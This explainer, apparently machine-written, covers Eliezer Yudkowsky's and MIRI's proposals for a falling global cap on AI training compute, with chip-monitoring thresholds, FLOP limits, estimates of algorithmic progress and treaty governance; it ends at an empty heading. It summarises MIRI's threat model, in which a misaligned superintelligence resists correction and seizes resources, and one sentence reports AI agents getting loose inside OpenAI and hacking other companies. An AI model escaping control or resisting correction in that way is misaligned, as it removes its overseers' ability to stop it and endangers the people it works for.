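# Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a falling worldwide limit on AI training compute

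## What did Yudkowsky ask for, and how has the request changed since 2023?

In a March 2023 essay for TIME magazine, the American artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide legal limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. He wanted governments to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved. The limit was part of a plan to stop the development of AI more capable than humans. He and his colleagues have since published a book, a draft treaty and several shorter texts on the same plan. These later texts give controls on computer chips and research as much prominence as the limit on training, and sometimes more.

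Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build advanced AI safely, according to the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. The institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history, its staff worked on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky came to think this work would fail. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that on 1 April 2022, in a post framed as a joke but meant seriously, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The TIME essay followed a year later, and in January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive said that policy work offered some hope.

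### Why limit computing power?

Developers train a modern AI model rather than programming it line by line. They write a fairly small program that repeatedly adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside the model until its output comes close to what they want. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros.

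AI chips are processors specialised for this arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) built for data centres. NVIDIA's H100, often used as a reference point, performs about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 8.6 × 10^19 in a day at full speed. The same chips also run finished models for users, which is called inference.

A limit on training compute might have to fall over time for the same reason a fuel ration would. Suppose a government wants no car to travel more than 100 kilometres, and it can't watch the roads but can meter the fuel. If cars go 10 kilometres on a litre, a ration of 10 litres enforces the limit. If a manufacturer then brings out a car that goes 20 kilometres on a litre, the government has to cut the ration to 5 litres to keep that car within 100 kilometres. In AI, training compute is the fuel, and the distance is what the finished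 model can do. The more efficient car corresponds to algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let developers reach a given capability with less training compute.

The comparison breaks down in one place. The government in the example knows which distance it wants to prevent, and in AI nobody does.

Yudkowsky believes that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would kill everyone on Earth if developers built it with anything like present methods. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), which he wrote with Rob Bensinger, Nate Soares and others, argues that developers cannot reliably choose the goals that training puts into a model. On this account, a very capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction and gather resources, which would bring it into conflict with the people who need them. Humans would also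 have to get the first such system right, because they would not get a second attempt. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

That figure is high even among people who take the danger seriously. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural network research, suggested 10 percent over twenty years as a reasonable number to give governments, though he said in April 2024 that he himself thought the risk was above 50 percent. Kraus, who reviewed Yudkowsky's book for the legal and security site Lawfare, thinks the case rests on unsettled questions.

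Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that nobody can calculate in advance what will happen at which point, and that a laboratory could cross a critical line without noticing. If he is right, a law against superintelligence itself would be hard to enforce, because a regulator might not learn that a model had broken it until the model existed. Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, but developers can estimate it before a run begins, so an inspector can check it in advance.

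### The TIME essay

Yudkowsky made his request in response to an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatures at the time, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The number later passed 30,000, according to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*.

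Yudkowsky did not sign. He thought the pause better than nothing and far too short. The field had needed more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, he wrote, and making superintelligence safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. On that estimate the world needed some thirty years, and the letter offered it six months. His own demands came in this order:

1. An indefinite and worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries.
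2. The closure of all large GPU clusters, the computer farms where companies refine the most powerful models, and an end to the large training runs already under way.
3. A ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, which governments would move "downward over the coming years" to offset more efficient algorithms. Here he repeated that governments and militaries get no exception.
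4. Immediate agreements between countries, so that the forbidden work does not simply move abroad.
5. Tracking of every GPU sold.
6. Force as a last resort, up to an airstrike on a rogue data centre in a country outside the agreement.

Yudkowsky's TIME piece describes the falling limit in a single sentence. He didn't say what the limit should be, how fast it should fall, or who would decide either, and he didn't define a "large" cluster or a "large" run. A short deadline may explain some of these omissions. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he recalled that TIME gave him one day to write the piece.

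The plan calls for lowering the ceiling over time because algorithms improve. Once governments had closed the large clusters, universities, companies and homes would still have smaller collections of chips. A training run on those chips might be harmless in 2023 but dangerous a decade later because someone had found a better algorithm, so a fixed ceiling would gradually stop protecting people.

He considered one exemption, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers would not be allowed to train such a system on internet text, and would have to stop training before it began to talk or plan. He said he would drop the exemption immediately if it complicated the issue.

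In notes added on 30 and 31 March, mostly to answer critics of the passage on airstrikes, Yudkowsky also clarified who would have to agree. His plan did not require every country to sign, which he thought would be impossible. A coalition of nuclear powers could adopt the limits and hold outsiders to them. He did not expect this to happen. He called the policy a last resort, and said he had spent twenty years trying to make sure the world had other options.

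### From training runs to chips and research

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The book made the argument for general readers and became a bestseller. It proposed limiting how many advanced AI chips anyone could keep outside international monitoring, rather than how much computation a training run could use.

The book's website carried a much more detailed text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its unnamed drafters warn that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and ask readers to treat their numbers as guesses. Yudkowsky has since described the draft as his organisation's, so it is fairer to attribute it to MIRI than to him personally.

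The drafters finally put figures on the ceiling. Member countries would ban training runs above a stated number of FLOP, set a lower limit for post-training (further training after a model's first large run), and require many smaller runs to be reported in advance. Because the point at which training becomes dangerous is unknown, the drafters added a presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

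The draft treaty is milder on large clusters than Yudkowsky's essay, which called for shutting them down. Countries would move all but small groups of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors from a new International Superintelligence Agency could monitor their use. Existing AI services could continue, and operators would have to switch chips off only where inspectors could not verify that they weren't being used for forbidden work. The draft also expands the list of possible exemptions. The agency's executive council could, by a two-thirds vote, allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

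In other respects, the draft treaty goes further than Yudkowsky did in 2023. He had asked governments to track GPUs when they were sold. Under the treaty, monitoring would begin with the fabrication of memory and logic chips, and anyone moving AI chips would have to give two weeks' notice. Members would also try to cut off all access to the chips for countries that stayed out.

The largest addition is a set of restrictions on research, including research that would make AI training more efficient. In the essay, Yudkowsky assumed that algorithms would keep improving and proposed lowering the compute ceiling to match. The drafters also try to stop the improvement. This is far more intrusive, since it restricts scientists who may never train a large model, but it follows from the same worry about more efficient algorithms.

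MIRI's Technical Governance Team then reworked the draft, releasing a new version in November 2025 that appeared in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI, in July 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Yudkowsky is not an author. The coalition would limit the scale of training through FLOP thresholds, track chips to verify compliance, and prohibit dangerous research. People could still use current AI applications that are safe.

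Scher and colleagues believe this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They add that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective, which is the problem the falling ceiling of 2023 was meant to solve. They concede that the political will does not exist yet.

Yudkowsky restated the request in his own words in April 2026, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He wrote it after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and most of the essay argues that individual violence is wrong and would not work. In passing, he proposes what he thinks would work, a law against any further escalation of AI capabilities. He explains that governments would gather the expensive specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and permit their use only under international supervision. The supervision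 would cover chips that run large models as well as chips that train them, so it would go further than a ceiling on training.

Yudkowsky concentrates on chips because, he argues, they are scarce, while land for data centres is plentiful and researchers are replaceable. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer wanted, and NVIDIA would go on selling everything it could make. He wants the limit to apply worldwide for the same reason. When the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. The backers later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules.

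In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (September 2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien reviewed a year in which AI agents got loose inside OpenAI and then hacked other companies, and considered how well the original book had aged.

Yudkowsky's April 2026 summary of the draft treaty mentions no limit on training compute, fixed or falling. The omission doesn't show that he has given up on a falling limit, because he presents the summary as only a short explanation of the treaty, and the treaty does contain training limits. But it has no timetable for lowering them. The new agency would decide whether to lower or raise them as it learned more about what smaller models can do.

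## How much training compute would be allowed?

The only numerical limit in the 2025 book is on chips. Yudkowsky and Soares thought the safest course was to set it low, at about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Keeping nine in a garage would be illegal unless an international authority was monitoring them.

*Article II* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would require monitoring of any group of AI chips with more combined speed than 16 H100s. The drafters note that this is twice the level the book treats as clearly safe, but is probably still safe for some time. The limit is measured in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work on the same job, or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is more than internet connections outside data centres carry. An owner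 could run two standard eight-chip H100 servers without monitoring, but a third in the same building would exceed the limit.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that many, according to the notes to *Article V* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which also say that the limit might have to be lowered to eight.

### Would the chip limit reach ordinary computers?

Critics of the book singled out its eight-GPU threshold. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, contrasted it with the tens of thousands of GPUs in a frontier training run. She wrote that mainstream AI safety organisations think the book's policies would be impossible to implement and would wreck the world economy if they were implemented. Her comparison conflates the threshold for oversight with the separate limits on training. A data centre with tens of thousands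 of chips could stay open under inspection, and most of the economic damage would come from the limits on what its owners could train there. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an equally hostile review, describes the threshold more exactly as a ban on possessing more than eight state-of-the-art GPUs without oversight.

A longer argument took place in the comments under Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher William MacAskill had criticised the book, and one commenter, guessing at his objection, summarised its policy as "banning anyone from having more than 8 GPUs". Another called this a straw man. Eight is the level at which monitoring would begin, and readers who hear "GPU" tend to think of the card in a gaming computer. (MacAskill himself replied that he did not oppose government monitoring of computing power.)

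The same commenter had quoted the book's website, which described AI chips as tens to thousands of times better at AI work than ordinary processors. A critic objected that this was the wrong comparison because the rule would apply to consumer graphics cards first. Someone who had helped write the passage largely conceded the point, writing that the gap between an H100 and a top consumer card is probably less than tenfold and that some desktop cards NVIDIA markets for AI come within a factor of three. This contributor expected the treaty to control those cards and thought the world could bear that, whereas a ban on laptops would be very costly or impossible.

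Owning one such card would not break the rule, though. Someone whose cards each had a third of an H100's speed would need 49 of them in one place to exceed the draft treaty's limit, and nearly all gamers and hobbyists have far fewer. Countries would also make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, so the purchase of a single very powerful chip might be recorded. The line between an AI chip and an ordinary one remains vague, and the draft leaves it to the treaty's technical staff.

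Under the heading *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, the book's website concedes that a limit set too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects. Few would be affected because nine H100s would cost at least $270,000. The website says that everyone would die if the limit were set too high.

### Three limits on training

The chip limit restricts how fast anyone can compute without inspection, and a second set of limits restricts the total computation in a training run. *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It website contains three levels, which Scher and colleagues later named and included in their own agreement. The last two columns of the table show how long 16 H100s would take to reach each level.

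| Limit | FLOP | Rule above this level | At full speed | At 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Advance report, approval and inspection | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 | Ban on further training of an existing model | 73 days | 6 months |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 | Ban on all training | 730 days | 5 years |

Below 10^22 FLOP, no training run would need approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would hand over the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. Under the draft treaty, a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would have to approve each run in writing and developers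 could use only techniques on an approved list. In both versions the authority could pause a run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

The times in the table come from dividing the number of operations by the chips' speed. Sixteen chips at 990 trillion operations a second together perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, or 1.37 × 10^21 a day. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of full speed is a more cautious assumption. The drafters' own times match the full-speed column because they assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit. They call that realistic but optimistic. A developer could not avoid the limit by using numbers with fewer bits, since the treaty counts operations either as they are or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher.

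So someone with 16 unmonitored chips could pass the lowest limit in a few weeks but would need years to reach the highest. The drafters chose the two sets of limits to fit together this way. The fit is weaker for post-training, because the same owner could make a forbidden modification to an existing model in about six months.

The agreement limits post-training because powerful models already exist. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had published the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of many of them. Such counts can miss many models. Epoch AI's *Model counts* warns that, well below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times the institute's projections. Governments can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so the agreement lets everyone keep using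 older models and bans only large changes to them.

This exemption would cover any model that existed when the agreement took effect. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, judged that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and imagined the agreement starting one or two years later. Every year of delay adds stronger models to the exempt group. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal would not be invasive enough if a model capable of catastrophe already existed, because governments would then have to control its use as well as its training.

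The exceptions for purposes such as medical technology could also allow runs in the middle band to be approved by default. In the MIRI agreement, either the United States or China could veto an exception.

### How do the limits compare with existing models and laws?

The Strict Threshold is less compute than it took to train some models that were already well short of the frontier in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 to train gpt-oss-120B, which is free to download. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI. About a thousand H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could finish it in a month.

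In *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that training Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and notes that GPT-4 used a similar amount. The 2023 open letter that Yudkowsky thought too weak called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. MIRI's ban would begin at roughly a sixteenth of GPT-4's training compute.

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is 500 times the Strict Threshold, and 16 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would take about 2,500 years to match it. Newer models have probably used more compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, as PC Gamer reported in *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*.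 He gave no FLOP figure, but even if those chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at 40 percent of full speed, they would pass the Strict Threshold in about seven hours.

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 also set thresholds for training compute, at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively. Developers who cross them may continue training but take on duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. MIRI would ban training at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one.

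The numbers are not perfectly comparable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final large run, while the EU counts all computation used to improve a model before release, including what is used to generate synthetic training data. The draft treaty defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, which would exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data. A developer could therefore use a large old model to generate training data for a small new one without that computation counting. Inspectors would see the data only if the new model took more than 10^22 FLOP to train.

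Scher and colleagues cite arms control as a precedent for setting a ceiling below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships to comply. The AI agreement would be less strict in this respect, since its members would keep their old models.

### Why so low?

MIRI would rather limit what AI systems can do, but it settles for limiting training compute because developers can estimate that before they start. This makes them less likely to break the law by accident.

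Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Researchers have found scaling laws that predict how a model's error falls as training compute rises. This error measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. To forecast danger, someone would have to connect it to abilities in the real world. The laws also hold only for fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly.

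Given this ignorance, MIRI recommends a safety margin. It compares the situation to that of a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is, and who should therefore brake. Two other considerations favor a lower limit. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, so dangerous capabilities might be close. Algorithms would also improve before the agreement took effect, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve more than it does now.

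The lower limit was chosen because models at the 10^22 scale have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to train anything larger by mistake.

### Is compute the right thing to limit?

Compute predicts ability only loosely, as OpenAI's models illustrate. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5's successor, GPT-5, took less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to better returns from post-training.

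MIRI concedes that the link is loose, and argues that it would tighten if governments restricted research on algorithms. That seems right, but it means the compute limit would not be enough on its own. The examples also concern models of broadly similar scale, so they are good evidence that an inspector could not tell a safe run from a dangerous one twice its size, but much weaker evidence against a limit 500 times smaller than the largest known run.

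*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that a model's practical abilities sometimes seem to jump, even though its statistical error falls smoothly with more compute. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, the model did far better than chance. Some researchers think such jumps only reflect how the tests are scored. If the jumps are real, regulators who raised the limit in small steps might get no warning before a dangerous ability appeared, which favours a wide safety margin.

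The article recommends treating a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as an end in itself. MIRI's middle band works that way, but the ban at 10^24 does not. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests and paperwork, whereas under a ban the developer can't train the model without an exception. An imprecise measure therefore does more harm in MIRI's scheme than in the European one, and the case for accepting that harm depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

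Post-training and inference are harder for MIRI to address. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is only 2 percent of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, but MIRI acknowledges that researchers don't understand well how much a given amount of post-training adds to a model's abilities. None of the three limits covers inference, so a company could get better results from an old model without further training, by letting it work longer on each problem or finding better ways to prompt it. Scher and colleagues cite OpenAI's o-series models, which rely on extra compute when answering, as an early sign that large training runs may come to matter less. They warn that a breakthrough of this kind would pose a major risk to the agreement and could come with little notice.

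MIRI says that a limit set too low would deprive people of huge benefits. A critic could fairly ask why the limit should be so far below models that millions of people already use without disaster. MIRI answers that it does not aim to freeze AI at its present level. It expects, or at least hopes, that the dangerous level is somewhere above today's best models, but because it cannot say how far above, it wants new models to stay below them.

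The fog argument supports a low limit, but it would support 10^23 FLOP as well as 10^24. MIRI doesn't go lower because people would lose valuable models and small runs are hard to police. MIRI says it is not tied to its numbers, and describes adopting them as "taking a gamble" that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available before the agreement. The Monitored Threshold involves a second gamble, that illicit research after the ban would not make 10^22 FLOP enough to train one.

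## How would the limit come down, and could it fall fast enough?

A falling cap has to shrink as quickly as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that each year developers need r times less training compute to reach the same capability. If the cap starts at C0 FLOP and is meant to hold capability constant, then after t years it should be:

cap(t) = C0 / r^t

If the cap starts at MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and falls by a factor of 3 each year, it will be about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. It will take about 4.2 years to reach 10^22, the level below which MIRI would let anyone train without permission. If the cap falls by a factor of 10 each year, it will reach that level in two years.

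The cap would fall within reach of ordinary hardware sooner than that. One H100 running at full speed for a year performs about 3.1 × 10^22 operations. At r = 3, the cap falls to that level within about 3.2 years, and from then on one person could break it by running one chip for a year. Inspection would become difficult even earlier, because the limit on unmonitored chips has to fall too. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. To keep that two-year margin, governments would have to cut the chip limit to a third of its previous level every year, and after about two and a half years it would be a single H100.

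### How fast is training getting cheaper?

The usual figure for r, about 3, comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, in their central estimate, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes r about 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of roughly 2 to 6.

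Ho's 2024 data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first large training run. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also co-wrote, gives a central estimate of 6, but the estimate ranges from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models is used to calibrate it.

When MIRI explained its thresholds, it mentioned forthcoming data that pointed to a much faster trend. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* presented that data in December 2025. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI agreement, grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median line showed a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and an average using weights he chose by judgement showed a 60-fold fall.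 He expects a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

A critic commenting on the full version of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* thought the method was unreliable, since it gave about 2× per year for one score and about 30,000× for another. Scher replied that he didn't trust the exact figure either, but that even the lower results were generally above the 3× he used to believe. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress, and their forecasts were close to each other. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that within a year someone would match its score with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the critic predicted 3 × 10^23. At either rate, the score of a model trained with nearly four times the Strict Threshold could be matched by one trained under the threshold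 about half a year later.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho raises his estimate of r to around 10 once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and accepts a criticism that his 2024 method could have overstated the growth rate by as much as ninefold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60.

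The table applies the formula to that spread, starting from 10^24 FLOP and 16 unmonitored H100s.

| Yearly gain (r) | Cap after one year (FLOP) | Years until the chip limit is one H100 | Years until one H100 can reach the cap in a year | Years until the cap is 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
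| 20 | 5.0 × 10^22 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The bottom rows probably overstate the problem. Scher measured what he calls catch-up, which is how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute after somebody first reaches it. Followers can copy the leader's methods and train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from, using 3 percent of the training compute. But distillation does not let a developer go beyond what the best existing models can do. If the whole world stopped training larger models, followers could still catch up with the old ones, which the agreement exempts, but they would then have no better models to copy. For preventing superintelligence, the relevant rate is progress at the frontier,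 which is harder to measure and may well be slower.

### Would the gains continue under a cap?

All these estimates come from years when developers were also spending far more on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether algorithmic progress can be separated from growth in compute. They removed the improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

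They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small models, the gain over the same period was less than a hundredfold.

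Developers of notable models had been increasing their compute about fourfold a year, so some of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas may have come from a few old ideas working better at larger scale. A cap would stop those gains and also make new ideas harder to find, since a method that only helps large models looks unimpressive in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. If so, r under a cap would be lower than the historical figures, and the cap could come down more slowly.

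Building a treaty on this result alone would be risky. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the result depends on extrapolating a long way from them. The experiments also did not test better training data or post-training. Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the recent gains, and he points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The slow progress was also found at scales too small to help a treaty much. The 2023 scale in the study is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which one H100 can reach in five months at full speed. A developer working just under a cap of 10^24 FLOP would still get the full benefit of the transformer.

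### Why restrict research as well?

MIRI's research ban is meant to keep r as close to 1 as possible. If r stayed near 1, the cap would hardly need to fall. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

The alternative is to keep lowering the limit as far as the formula requires. Scher and colleagues use the older figure of 3 and still conclude that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these machines and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably fail if, for example, a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

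Progress also comes in jumps that an average rate doesn't show. According to Ho's 2024 study, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The later move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. A regulator who roughly halved the cap at each step could fall years behind because of one discovery, possibly without learning of it.

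*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* restricts any change to the methods behind frontier models that makes the models more capable or efficient. It also covers training spread across many sites or designed for consumer hardware, research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The agency would sort this work into a controlled category, which researchers could continue under monitoring, and a banned one. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

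The MIRI agreement is narrower, restricting only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It expressly permits work on applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Its list of approved techniques for training runs above 10^22 FLOP helps enforce the research ban. Someone who discovered a better algorithm in secret could not use it in a large supervised run without revealing that they had done the research, though nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP.

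The most obvious objection to restricting research is that governments would be telling scientists what they may think about and publish. Scher and colleagues accept that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that capability comes from both compute and algorithms, so a limit on one leaves the other free to grow. They also cite precedents such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, another of their precedents, biologists agreed among themselves not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

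These precedents are weaker than they look. American courts have never settled whether the nuclear secrecy rule is constitutional when applied to information that private citizens produce. The biologists at Asilomar gave up a few especially dangerous experiments, whereas MIRI wants to halt the main line of work in a large industry whose methods are already public. The boundary would also be hard to draw, because a more efficient way of training a medical model may work just as well on a general one. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that a cap would itself slow the search for better algorithms, governments might need less of a ban than MIRI proposes.

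Secret work is a separate problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also pay the researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists. This would be manageable if only the top few hundred can make progress, but not if anyone with basic training can, because tens of millions of people may have that training. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state unwilling to open its classified programmes could not prove to its rivals that it was obeying the ban.

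The ban is weakest against other approaches to AI, such as designs modelled closely on the brain, because a new approach might need so little compute that it would fall below any cap. The draft treaty therefore restricts all research beyond machine learning, while the MIRI agreement would extend its restrictions to any other approach that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that such work might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which is the kind of project their monitoring would be least likely to find.

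### Who could lower the number?

If some research continued despite the ban, someone would have to lower the cap. Under the draft treaty, the agency's Director-General could change the training limits immediately where waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's 15 members would be the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by region. They would first seek consensus and, if they hadn't reached it after 24 hours, decide by a majority of those voting. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could lower the cap for every country in the treaty, even if the United States and China objected.

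Scher and colleagues keep the 30-day power, but their council would initially have two members, the United States and China. Both must agree, so either could let an emergency cut lapse. This design is more realistic about which countries could make an agreement work, but it gives the two countries with the most to gain from larger training runs a veto over every reduction.

Like the draft treaty, the MIRI agreement has no timetable for cuts, so neither is strictly a ratchet. The rules lean slightly towards cuts, because a security risk is much more likely to justify an emergency cut than an emergency increase. But if the members disagree or do nothing, the cap stays the same. At r = 3, a cap left unchanged for a year becomes three times looser in effect.

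The draft treaty gives the council some basis for its decisions, because the agency could test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits were still safe. The members would review the treaty at a full conference every three years. At r = 3, the cap should fall 27-fold in that time.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil came closer to Yudkowsky's idea in a treaty they drafted in 2023. They too would have banned AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. An article on threshold revisions would require countries to meet at least once a year to review the ban's level. The stated reason is that dangerous AI will need less compute over time. However, countries would not have to lower the limit, and the proposed international agency could lift the ban if the agency learned to build advanced AI safely.

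There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to a council, because nobody knows r, the factor by which algorithms become more efficient each year. If a treaty cut the cap threefold each year while r was actually 20, the cap would be 44 times too high after two years. If the research ban worked and r stayed near 1, the same cuts would needlessly destroy useful small-scale AI. A better rule might be an automatic cut that members could vote to cancel. The cuts could still be too slow, but a deadlock would then tighten the limit instead of loosening it. Neither MIRI's texts nor the 2023 draft contain such a rule.

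### What if AI systems do the research?

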